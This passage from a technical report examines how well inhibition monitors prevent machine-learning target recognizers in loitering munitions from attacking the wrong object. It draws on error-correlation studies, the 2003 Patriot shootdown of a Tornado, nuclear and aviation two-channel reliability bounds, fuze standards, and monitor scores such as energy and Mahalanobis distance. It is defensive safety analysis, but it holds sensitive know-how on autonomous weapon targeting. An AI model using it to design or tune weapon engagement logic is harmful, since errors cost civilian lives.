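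The authorities want coverage described in words and do not intend to quantify it. That may be reasonable for programmed flight controls, where an analyst can follow the logic from requirement to code. But an analyst could describe every difference between two trained networks and still not know how many of their errors coincide.

### Dependent failure analysis in cars

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls its version *dependent failure analysis*. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* gives the standard's definition of dependent failures as failures whose joint probability is not simply the product of their separate probabilities. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety Critical IP and SoCs*, the analyst looks for initiators, which are single root causes that make several elements fail, and for the coupling factors through which the failure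 spreads.

Project teams work from lists of failure initiators. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist from an open-source automotive project, begins with shared resources. It includes a shared library only if a feature and the safety mechanism protecting it both use the library. It also covers messages that are late, corrupted, repeated or lost.

Such a list would make it easy to find the munition's shared camera and processor. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) applies the analysis to a network that finds road lanes. It notes that two models that take images from the same camera might both fail if the sensor is corrupted.

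The tractor case is harder to categorize. Part 9 of the standard contains the dependent failure analysis, but ISO says this part does not address nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing has broken down. The aviation definition of a development error does not clearly cover the tractor case either. A training set without tractors might count as a requirements mistake, but only if someone had noticed that tractors were required.

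*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that existing failure analysis is adequate for learned components. Such components have their own kinds of faults, for instance in the training set or the network's structure, but the result is the same as for ordinary software, an incorrect output for some input. This is a fair argument about one component, but to assess a pair, an assessor also has to know which inputs produce the incorrect outputs.

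The remedies proposed for learned components resemble N-version programming. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes the kind of model and the training data as possible sources of diversity. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) adds a different development team for each component. It suggests treating an unwanted output from three or more redundant components as a safe fault if the components work independently. Knight and Leveson's results are a reason not to assume that they do.

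### What separate training data achieved

Gottschalk and colleagues tested pairs of small image classifiers, varying whether the two networks in each pair had the same training images, architecture and method of setting the initial weights. They ran each of the eight combinations ten times. They used 145,600 images of handwritten letters from EMNIST and 60,000 small colour photographs of animals and machines, in ten classes, from CIFAR10.

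When the two networks shared training images, giving them different architectures or initial weights hardly affected the correlation between their errors, which stayed at 0.71 on EMNIST and at 0.73 or 0.74 on CIFAR10. Only separate training images lowered it noticeably, and even then a statistical test rejected independence in every case.

The table compares shared and separate images, with architecture and initialization kept the same. The last two rows come from applying the joint failure formula to the measured values, assuming that both networks in a pair are equally accurate.

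| | EMNIST, shared images | EMNIST, separate images | CIFAR10, shared images | CIFAR10, separate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Average accuracy | 91.2% | 89.7% | 72.3% | 66.1% |
| Both networks wrong | 6.5% | 6.5% | 22% | 26% |
| Second wrong when first is wrong | 74% | 62% | 80% | 78% |

Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation on both datasets but did not reduce joint failures on either. On CIFAR10 the networks were wrong together more often than before, because each was wrong more often. Gottschalk and colleagues say they trained every network on half of the available images to keep the comparison fair, which leaves the loss of accuracy unexplained. A project with plenty of images for each component might do better.

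The result about architecture is also narrower than it sounds. The "different" network was the original two-layer design with a third layer added, and the two initialization methods were variants of the same method.

### Errors made with high confidence

Gottschalk and colleagues also divided the test images into eight equal groups by the two networks' confidence, measured by the entropy of their class scores. Entropy is low when a network gives nearly all its score to one class. When the networks differed in data, architecture and initialization, the correlation in the least confident group was 0.27 on EMNIST and 0.23 on CIFAR10. In the most confident group it was 1.0 and 0.99, so when one network was wrong, the other almost always was too. This would be a problem for a monitor built as a second classifier, because a recognizer nominates objects only when its own score is high.

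Wrong labels could produce the same numbers. If a clear photograph of a cat were labeled "dog", two good networks would both classify it as a cat with high confidence, and both would be marked wrong. They would share this error however differently they had been trained. This explanation fits the most confident group well, because its correlation stayed at 0.99 or above in every combination.

Wrong test labels explain the correlation less well in the less confident groups. In the third most confident group on CIFAR10, training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation from 0.94 to 0.81, whereas wrong test labels alone would have kept it high. Some of the confident errors were therefore probably real mistakes that the networks had learned from the same images.

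Gottschalk and colleagues do not report whether they checked the labels or how many errors each group contained, so the near-perfect overlap could come from a few mislabelled images. People could settle this by relabelling the images on which both networks confidently fail, without seeing the old labels or the networks' answers.

Labels can also hide joint failures. If annotators marked burnt-out tanks as valid targets in both the training and the test images, a trial would count the nomination of a wreck as correct, and nobody would check what the monitor did.

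### Training networks to disagree

Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to remove the dependence through training. They added a penalty that applies when one network is wrong and grows with the probability the other network gives to the same wrong answer. On EMNIST, a very heavy penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. A light penalty was more useful, lowering the correlation to about 0.5 and raising the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point from the original 93.5%.

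With five networks, a heavy penalty lowered the average correlation to 0.43, mainly by making most of the networks much less accurate. One was still 91% accurate, but the other four had dropped to between 39% and 73%. Low correlation is therefore a poor goal by itself, since even a monitor that inhibited at random would be uncorrelated with the recognizer.

Changing the networks' views reduced shared errors more than any change in training. The 3D-MNIST dataset stores handwritten digits as three-dimensional shapes, and each of five networks was given a flat projection from a different angle. The average correlation between their errors was about 0.25 without any penalty, and adding the penalty brought no further benefit. Individual networks were right on only 70% to 82% of the digits, but at least one of the five was right on 97%, although a real system would still need a way to identify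 which one. By the same formula as before, when one network was wrong, a second was also wrong over 40% of the time.

These results come from tiny images and very simple networks, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that findings from different angles on a digit do not transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Every test image also belonged to a class that the networks had learned, so the experiments did not test an unfamiliar object like the tractor. Both networks also performed the same task, whereas a monitor's task usually differs from the recognizer's.

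### Newer and larger models

More recent studies cover much larger models, but they too measured classifiers, language models or vision-language models rather than an object detector paired with a monitor.

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found only positive correlations between the errors of different models. On image data, the errors of two convolutional networks, the type Gottschalk and colleagues used, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model. Basing the monitor on a different kind of model from the recognizer may therefore help more than the EMNIST and CIFAR10 results suggest.

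A shared origin can also lead two models to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same base architecture. One model that handles images and text agreed with a related text-only model 97% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more, even across developers, so replacing both the recognizer and the monitor with more accurate models may make them more likely to share an error when both are wrong.

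Running the same model again adds very little. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six vision-language models each tried three times to follow paths through the same images. Chance-corrected agreement between a model's runs on which images it got right ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong answer 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. *LAION-C* (2025) reports agreement of only 0.15 to 0.45 between vision models and people, on the same kind of scale. This gives some support to using people to relabel confident errors.

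Errors that many models share also seem more likely to persist when the image is altered. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) took images that a model got wrong, counted how many models from other groups gave the same wrong answer, and then altered the images. In one of two test domains, the wrong answer persisted 61% of the time if at least three quarters of the other models shared it, and 27% if no more than a quarter did. In the other domain, the rates were 19% and 6%.

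This is a problem for an error predictor that alters the input slightly and inhibits the weapon if the answer changes, because the shared errors would be the least likely to change. However, the analysis did not control for the models' confidence, and it comes with a warning that agreement between models cannot show whether the original label was right.

### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. Although the Patriot's software used criteria programmed by people rather than machine learning, it had one function that classified targets and another that could have stopped the attack. The official inquiry examined both.

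The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its system displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were very broad, and the Tornado's flight profile met them as it began its descent. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

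Identification friend or foe (IFF) could have stopped the attack. A ground unit sends a coded signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Patriot interrogated the Tornado in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, and received no reply. The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault unknown to the crew, most likely a type of power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning.

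In this report's terms, IFF worked as an inhibition monitor that permits an engagement unless it receives a reply. Such a monitor cannot distinguish a friend with a dead transponder from an enemy.

The overbroad classification criteria and the transponder's power failure were separate root causes. Neither caused the other, and the power failure did not cause the aircraft's missile-like descent. But the recognizer and the monitor were not independent, because the lack of an IFF reply was also one of the characteristics the Patriot used to classify a target as hostile. The Board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The missing reply therefore contributed to the failure of both the recognizer and the monitor, while the broad criteria contributed only to the recognizer's failure.

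Interrogating the Tornado therefore added almost nothing as a check on the classification. If a reply rules out the classification, every friendly aircraft that the system mistakes for a missile has not replied. Interrogating the aircraft again helps only if the fault is intermittent. IFF could still prevent many attacks across all friendly aircraft, but its conditional miss rate on these errors would be close to 100%.

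The battery was missing communications equipment that was still on its way from the United States, and this weakened two other protections. The crew could not see the wider air picture, which the Board thought would probably have helped them recognize a friendly aircraft. The battery also had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, and the Board believed the lack of voice and data links might have made the codes harder to obtain. The Board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure aboard the Tornado might have disabled Mode 1 as well.

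The human check depended on the classifier too. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's record in the war, including this shootdown and two other friendly-fire incidents. It concluded that Mode 4 had performed very poorly and that many training exercises had already shown this. With about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot fire units, even a very unlikely failure had many chances to occur. The board also warned that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents, and the Tornado's power failure remains an inference.

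Ground crew tested the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before engine start and found it working, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any interrogation during the mission. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning come on for every type of IFF failure.

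## Arranging the checks: what safety engineering requires of a monitor

When the Tornado sent no IFF reply, the Patriot battery remained free to fire. The Patriot's designers had little choice, because a hostile missile never replies either. The designer of an on-board monitor can choose the opposite rule and let the weapon engage only after every check has passed. Safety engineers combined complex components with simple checks long before machine learning, and their methods show which checks can support a safety claim.

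### Doer and checker

A common arrangement is the *doer/checker* pattern, in which the doer performs the task and the checker blocks the doer's output if it fails a safety test. The doer can be as complicated as the task requires, because the safety argument depends on the checker, which engineers keep small enough to analyse thoroughly. In a weapon, the recognizer is the doer and the inhibition monitor is the checker.

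The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, applies this idea to control systems. A complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple, well-tested one stands by. Decision logic switches control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover it. The logic uses only the machine's current state and the limits within which recovery is possible, so it doesn't have to assess whether the complex controller's commands are good.

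The standards body ASTM applied a similar arrangement, called *runtime assurance*, to aircraft in its standard F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* explains how the 2017 edition works. Engineers treat the AI component's output as unassured even when its inputs are good. A separately certified monitor, written as conventional software, checks the component's behaviour in flight. If the monitor finds a problem, a switch passes control to an assured fallback, which may do less but keeps the aircraft safe.

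He and Schumann's own system steers a taxiing aircraft. A neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line. They added a second network, and their monitor can switch to it before resorting to the fallback. They regard this choice as assured because simulated runs had shown where each network performs well. But the monitor cannot confirm that the second network's estimate is right, because it has no access to the aircraft's true position, so the assurance depends entirely on the quality of the simulations.

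A weapon's fallback is simpler because it can just withhold the attack. The monitor must still act before a diving munition reaches the point where it can no longer turn away, which plays the same role as the recovery limit in Simplex.

The doer must also be unable to overrule the checker. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005, although it had plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers managed the pumping of fuel between tanks, with the one rated healthier in charge. A fault kept that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored fuel levels and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer disregarded the unit's warning unless both fuel computers had failed.

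Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added that condition to avoid false alarms. The investigators recommended that the separate unit always be able to trigger the warning. A weapon designer would make the same mistake by letting a very high recognizer score override the monitor.

### A checker that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby also give a mathematical reason to prefer a simple checker. Their work grew out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the target was at most one failure per thousand demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might reasonably believe its design contains no faults.

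They call a channel *perfect* if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. A channel either has this property or lacks it, and an unsure assessor can give a probability that it is imperfect. Let pA be the probability that channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that channel B is imperfect. Then

p(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of system failure on a given demand is then at most the probability that A fails on that demand and B is imperfect. B's imperfection is a fact about its whole design, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on one demand. Littlewood and Rushby can therefore multiply the probability that A fails by the probability that B is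 imperfect.

This avoids the problem that some opportunities are harder than others, which ruled out multiplying two failure rates. A hard opportunity makes a recognizer error more likely, but a perfect monitor works equally well on hard and easy opportunities.

The recognizer in the earlier example errs on 2.09% of opportunities. If an assessor judged that a simple monitor had a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound would be about 21 joint failures per 100,000 opportunities, compared with 801 for the original monitor. But the 21 is an average over a 99% chance of no joint failures and a 1% chance of up to 2,090. Every munition of that type would carry the same monitor design, so any flaw in it would affect the whole stock.

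The bound also assumes that the assessor knows pA and pB. In practice, assessors have only beliefs about them, and evidence about one channel can affect beliefs about the other. If the recognizer fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor should also doubt a monitor built to the same requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume that such a fault always makes both fail:

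p(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

They suggest plausible values for a well-built system of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB. The total is then about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. If pA and pB both fell to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. Once the channels are this good, improving them further hardly lowers the total unless the common faults also become less likely.

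Littlewood and Rushby use a similar formula for the rate of undetected failures when a monitor supervises a working component. The formula has a separate term for failures of shared mechanisms, such as a common sensor. If the monitor uses the recognizer's camera, any camera fault that defeats both belongs in that term, and no proof about the monitor's software can reduce the term.

A learned monitor rarely qualifies as possibly perfect, because a single miss in testing proves it imperfect. pB is then 1, and the bound is just the recognizer's own error rate. Dario and colleagues' novelty monitor for runway images missed about four-fifths of the detector's errors on uncorrupted images. Such a monitor may still be useful, but its value depends on its conditional miss rate, which must be measured.

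In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", meaning its failure probability is small enough to ignore in practice. A monitor that misses several percent of errors does not meet that condition either.

### When the checker has to perceive

Part of a learned monitor could be perfect. For example, software can compare an image's brightness with a limit correctly every time, but the comparison is useful only if unusual brightness is a good sign that the recognizer may be wrong.

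Littlewood and Rushby illustrate the difference with American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went through a series of stalls in May 1997. A monitor checked one of the aircraft's data buses, which carry signals between systems, by testing whether the data were physically plausible. It treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as evidence of a faulty bus. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the instrument displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover.

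The monitor had done what its designers specified. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that how well a monitored property matches the danger it represents varies from one occasion to another. Engineers therefore have to measure the match as a reliability rather than call it perfect. The incident also shows that a false alarm can be dangerous, which matters for a weapon that defends people against an incoming attack.

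Some dangers have a simple, dependable sign. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. A monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. It doesn't need to identify the obstacle, because stopping for a box does little harm.

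Emergency braking is harder if a car should stop for pedestrians but only slow slightly for moving vehicles. The laser cannot tell them apart, and stopping for everything would make the car much less usable. A camera image may show the difference, but interpreting it usually takes another learned model. Once a rule refers to a "pedestrian" or an "armoured vehicle", the checker has to recognize objects, and it can make the same kinds of error as the doer.

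A better specification may not solve this problem. Dario and colleagues observe that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating domain.

Littlewood and Rushby advise designers to take the monitored properties from the system's safety case (the structured argument that it is safe) instead of from the doer's technical requirements. On the A340, such a monitor would have checked how fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier than checking for a low level in the engine tanks. For a weapon, "the score exceeds 0.80" is a technical requirement of the recognizer, while "the munition never attacks outside the permitted area" is a property from the safety case. If engineers can express such a property formally, software tools can generate a provably correct monitor from it.

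### Integrity levels and civil guidance

Car and aircraft standards let developers apply less rigour to one component if an independent component protects against its failures. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from ASIL A, the least demanding, to ASIL D. Requirements that need no ASIL fall under ordinary quality management (QM).

Part 9 of the standard allows *decomposition*, in which a developer divides one requirement between two elements. An ASIL D requirement can become two requirements at ASIL B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM. When one element is a safety mechanism for the other, the standard recommends giving the mechanism the higher level.

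Decomposition is valid only if the two elements are sufficiently independent, which the developer must show through dependent failure analysis. Without that independence, both elements keep the original level. The levels govern how rigorously people develop and check each element. They are not failure probabilities, so rating two elements ASIL B does not establish a conditional miss rate.

According to Littlewood and Rushby, aviation guidance similarly allows a system that needs Level A, the highest level of assurance, to combine a Level C operational channel with a Level A monitor.

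A weapon developer who borrowed this approach might like the split between D and QM, because it would allow ordinary development methods for the recognizer. All of the safety requirements would then fall on the monitor. A short program that enforces an area limit might meet them. A learned novelty monitor would have to meet the most demanding level even though its makers cannot trace its misses to particular lines of code. An equal split would be hard to justify if the recognizer and monitor were trained on the same images.

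More recent civil documents deal with learned components directly:

- UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, reached its third edition in 2023. It requires a safety case but does not prescribe an architecture, so a developer who relies on a monitor has to justify that reliance.
- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends road vehicle safety to AI. It includes redundancy and monitoring among the measures available to designers.
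- EASA's 2021 guidance on machine learning in aviation includes two objectives on risk mitigation, which He and Schumann list. Applicants must decide whether their evidence about the learning process and the system's explainability is sufficient, and add mitigation if it is not. EASA expanded the guidance in 2024.

Under EASA's approach, a monitor is one possible way to compensate for weak evidence about the learned component. Evidence about a recognizer is weakest where test and training images are missing, and a monitor trained on the same images is likely to help least in those cases.

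### What fuze designers require

Weapon designers have long had their own rule about independent checks. A fuze prevents a warhead from exploding by accident and detonates it at the intended moment. According to *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism, while those of the Second World War began to require two independent environmental conditions before *arming*, the step that makes the warhead ready to explode.

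The main American standard for fuze safety is MIL-STD-1316. US Military's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) confirmed that revision F, from 2017, remained valid. The previous revision, E, which Integrated Publishing reproduces in part, requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent unintended arming. The stimuli that release them must come from different environments, and at least one feature must respond to something that happens after launch begins. Designers must also avoid relying on conditions the fuze might encounter before launch.

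In an artillery shell, for example, one safety feature can respond to the shock of firing and another to the spin that the barrel gives the shell. A shell that falls off a lorry may receive a sharp shock, but it does not spin thousands of times a minute, so the second feature still keeps it from arming.

In *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*, Janow (2012), then chairman of the US Army's fuze safety board, previewed the standard's next revision, so the published text may differ in detail. His version required the control of safety features to be functionally isolated from the munition's other processes. If full isolation was technically impossible, any non-isolated component that helped enable a safety feature counted as part of the fuze and had to meet the same standard. If a designer applied this rule to engagement decisions, using an error predictor would make the recognizer's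 network part of the safety system, because the predictor depends on the network's internal values.

Redington gives the accepted probabilities of accidental arming as one in a million before launch and one in a thousand before the munition reaches a safe distance. Analysts estimate these probabilities with a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that could combine to cause an accident. When an accident requires two failures, they multiply the probabilities of each. This assumes the failures are independent, which the requirement for different environments helps to justify. NASA's *HR-31* requires space systems to tolerate any single failure and notes that redundancy alone does not meet the intent of this requirement.

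Redington reports that the Army board's guidance puts the failure probability of software and microprocessor logic at around 100%. An analyst can then leave the software out of the detailed analysis if the other safety features meet the target without it.

An assessor could treat a learned monitor the same way by setting its coverage to zero and calculating the risk that remains. If the weapon is still acceptable, errors in the estimated coverage cannot undermine the safety case. If not, the case depends on that estimate, and the assessor knows how much coverage the monitor must provide.

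A fuze's safety features establish that the munition has been launched and has travelled far enough away, but not that it has found a valid target. A monitor should still follow the same principle and base permission on signals that a harmless situation is unlikely to produce. A hot patch on cold ground is a poor basis because a tractor can produce one on a winter morning.

### What a simple check can claim

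None of the simple checks can distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle, so their value is open to question when the main danger is an attack on the wrong object. Their defenders can reply that a check only needs to support a narrower claim, such as "the munition never attacks outside the permitted area".

In a hypothetical example, a recognizer makes 100 wrong nominations across a district, 70 in fields and villages that the commander has excluded and 30 on roads that remain open to attack. If the map and position data are correct, an area check stops all 70 errors in the excluded places but none of the 30 on the roads. The check doesn't have to recognize anything, so it doesn't need the images that misled the recognizer.

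The area check has 70% coverage, only slightly better than the 62% of the learned monitor in the earlier example. Its main advantage is that an assessor can predict which errors it will stop. Its code is also short enough that a developer could plausibly claim it is perfect, so Littlewood and Rushby's bound can apply to attacks outside the permitted area, with allowances for wrong positions and other shared faults.

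The check also blocks attacks on real armoured vehicles in the fields, and its benefit depends on how well the map separates military from civilian activity. If farmers start moving their tractors by road, the software will work as well as before but protect fewer of them.

The reply therefore works for dangers that depend on place, time or the state of the equipment, but not for choices between objects inside the permitted area, where the weapon still depends on perception. A guarantee that the weapon will not attack outside that area does not assure a buyer that it will not attack a tractor inside it.

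### Permission logic for the infrared munition

Designers should begin with the checks that need no target recognition. These are the easiest to verify, and they leave fewer errors for the learned checks to catch. The table shows a possible set for the infrared munition in this order. Novelty and error prediction come last because they depend on the content of the image.

| Check | Condition for permission | Faults that must cause inhibition |
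|---|---|---|
| Area | The nominated object is inside the permitted area | Position sources disagree, or the map has expired |
| Time | The current time is within the authorised period | The clock has stopped or restarted |
| Altitude | Height and viewing angle are within the validated range | The altimeter reading is frozen |
| Sensor health | The camera passes its self-test and supplies sharp, recent images | Frames repeat or arrive late |
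| Weather | An instrument other than the camera gives readings within validated limits | The readings are missing or old |
| Novelty | The image is sufficiently similar to the training images | The monitor gives no answer in time |
| Error prediction | The recognizer's internal values are within their recorded ranges | The values are missing or come from another frame |

The area check must use the object's position, which may lie outside the permitted area even when the munition is inside it. Software calculates that position from the munition's own position, the camera's direction and the estimated range. An enemy can jam or falsify satellite navigation signals, so even this simple check depends on measurements that may be wrong.

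The munition may attack only if the recognizer nominates an object and all seven checks give permission for that same object, using recent data. Each permission expires after perhaps half a second unless the check renews it. A missing, late or garbled permission counts as a refusal. No check can give permission on behalf of another, and no recognizer score can replace a missing permission.

The attack also stays blocked when the munition's computer starts or restarts. NASA's *SWE-134* similarly requires safety-critical software to start in a known safe state, reject commands that would be hazardous in the order received, and require at least two independent actions for any operator override. With this logic, the voltage drop that stopped the monitor's processor in an earlier example would also stop the attack.

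Designers also have to decide what the munition does after an inhibition. If it keeps circling and re-examining the same tractor, the monitor could miss on any pass. If the chance of a miss is 5% on each pass and the passes are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 20 passes is about 64%. The logic should therefore record the inhibition and block further attacks near that spot for a set period. The munition also needs a safe way to end its flight, since it cannot circle forever.

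Requiring permission from every check increases false inhibitions. If each of the seven checks independently blocked 2% of correct engagements, together they would block about 13%. If they all blocked the same engagements, the total would stay at 2%. A designer may feel pressure to let some checks overrule others, as the A340's designers apparently did to avoid false alarms. Improving or removing a check that causes too many false inhibitions is safer than letting the recognizer override it.

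With this logic, the munition with the iced camera window would not attack the generator, because the blurred image would fail both the sensor health check and the novelty check. It would not attack the tractor in the field, provided someone had excluded farmland from the permitted area.

If the farmer drove the same tractor onto an open road before dawn, the five simpler checks would all correctly give permission. The novelty monitor would again fail to flag the tractor, and if the error predictor also failed to flag it, the munition would attack with all seven permissions.

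## Choosing how a learned monitor detects trouble

Once the farmer's tractor is on an open road, only the novelty monitor and the error predictor can stop the attack. Each reduces an image to a single score and inhibits the attack if the score crosses a limit. Designers usually set the limit from the training images, for instance so that 99% of them fall within it. This tells them roughly how often the monitor will interrupt in familiar conditions. The choice of score matters more than the limit because it determines which errors the monitor can detect, wherever the limit is set.

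Most of the published scores are designed for image classifiers. A weapon's recognizer will often be an object detector, and Dario and colleagues found very few methods made for those.

### Scores from the recognizer's output

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a *logit*. The *softmax* formula turns the logits z into confidence scores that add up to 1:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j

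The simplest monitor inhibits when the highest of these scores is too low. Dario and colleagues credit the idea to a 2017 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, who offered it as a baseline to improve on.

This monitor shares everything with the recognizer, including the final calculation. If the recognizer nominates objects that score above 0.80 and the monitor inhibits below 0.90, the pair behaves exactly like a recognizer with a threshold of 0.90. That threshold would have stopped the attack on the generator behind the iced window, which scored 0.88, but not the attack on the tractor, which scored 0.93. A threshold of 0.95 would have stopped both, but also every attack on an armoured vehicle that scored less than 0.95. The monitor cannot detect an error that scores as high as a typical correct answer.

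The *energy score*, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses information that softmax throws away:

E = −log(sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j)

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, an image with logits of 10 and 7 gets a confidence of 0.95 for the first class, and so does an image with logits of 3 and 0. Their energies are about −10 and −3, so a monitor that inhibits when energy is above −6 would inhibit only for the second image. When all the logits are low, the network has often found little evidence for any class, and energy can show this even when softmax confidence is high.

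If the recognizer has only one output, "armoured vehicle", energy is the negative of that output's logit. It adds nothing to the confidence score, which already rises and falls with the logit. More outputs would not necessarily help with the tractor. The hot block on dark ground that gave it a high confidence score would probably also give it a high logit, and so an ordinary energy.

### Distances between features

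Between the image and the logits, the network calculates *features*, a list of often several hundred numbers that summarize what it has extracted from the image. A monitor can store the features of the training images and measure how far a new image lies from them. The *Mahalanobis distance* d does this in units of the normal spread:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the new image's list of features, μ is the average list for a class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together.

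Suppose a monitor uses two unrelated features: how compact a hot patch is and how dark its surroundings are. Armoured vehicles average 8 for compactness, with a standard deviation of 1, and 6 for darkness, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The generator behind the iced window scores 5 and 4. It is three standard deviations from the average on compactness and four on darkness, so d is 5. If the features follow a bell curve, 99% of armoured vehicles have a d below about 3, so the monitor inhibits.

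The tractor's values of 7.6 and 6.2 give a d of less than 0.6, so it is closer to the average armoured vehicle than about 85% of real armoured vehicles are.

A *nearest-neighbour* monitor measures an object's distance to the closest stored training image, or to the tenth closest to reduce the influence of one odd image. It does not assume that the data has a particular shape. If winter and summer images form two separate clusters, a single Mahalanobis average falls in the empty space between them, and a monitor using that average would treat an object there as normal. The nearest-neighbour monitor would measure a large distance, because no training image is similar. It needs more memory, because the munition has to carry the stored features.

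The runway error predictor that Dario and colleagues built is related to these methods but needs less computation. It takes values from the layer just before the detector's output and sorts them into groups, each with its own permitted range. It sets these ranges using only correct detections, which is sensible because the detector's past mistakes would otherwise widen what the monitor accepts as normal.

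All these monitors depend on the recognizer's features as well as its training images. They miss any object whose features fall among those of real targets.

### Two objects with the same features

This weakness can be proved, and the proof is short. Let f(x) be the features that the recognizer calculates from image x. A monitor that works only from those features calculates its score as s(x) = g(f(x)), where g can be any formula or any network. Let a be an image of the tractor and b an image of an armoured vehicle. If f(a) = f(b), then

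s(a) = g(f(a)) = g(f(b)) = s(b)

This armoured vehicle and the tractor have equal scores, so the monitor either permits the weapon to attack both or inhibits both attacks, whatever the limit.

The proof holds however good g is. If the designer replaced a simple distance with an enormous network trained on a million labelled tractors, the network would still receive identical numbers for a and b. Combining scores does not help either. If one monitor used softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance and a learned error predictor, all calculated from the same features, the combination would still be a function of f(x), so an assessor should not count these as four checks.

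Two images hardly ever produce exactly the same several hundred decimals, so in principle a monitor could use a tiny difference to tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle. But two pictures of the same armoured vehicle also differ slightly, and a monitor that didn't tolerate that variation would block nearly everything. Without images of tractors, the designer can't know which tiny differences matter. A monitor that uses a distance score will miss the tractor if it falls within the normal scatter of armoured vehicles, as it did in the example.

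A network trained without images of tractors is not trained to distinguish them from armoured vehicles, but its features may still contain the information needed to do so. To find out, a designer can collect images of both, record the recognizer's features for each image, and train a small classifier on those features to separate the two. If the classifier works on new images, the information is there. If it fails, the designer can try features from an earlier layer, because later layers can discard information but cannot recover it.

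Even when a network's features contain the relevant information, a distance score may not use it. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used CLIP, a network that places images and text in a common feature space, to classify military vehicles in 289 images cut from three videos filmed in Ukraine. CLIP was right on 81% and 88% of the images from two of the videos, so its features must have contained much information about vehicle type. Yet the distances between images mainly reflected which video they came from, and vehicles of the same class did not consistently group together. A novelty monitor based on distance in that space might flag a new road or a change in the weather but miss a new kind of vehicle.

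### Monitors that work from the image itself

A designer can avoid the recognizer's features by building a monitor that processes the image separately. An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from it. Its designer trains it on the recognizer's images and uses the rebuilding error as the score:

error = sum over all pixels of (original − rebuilt)²

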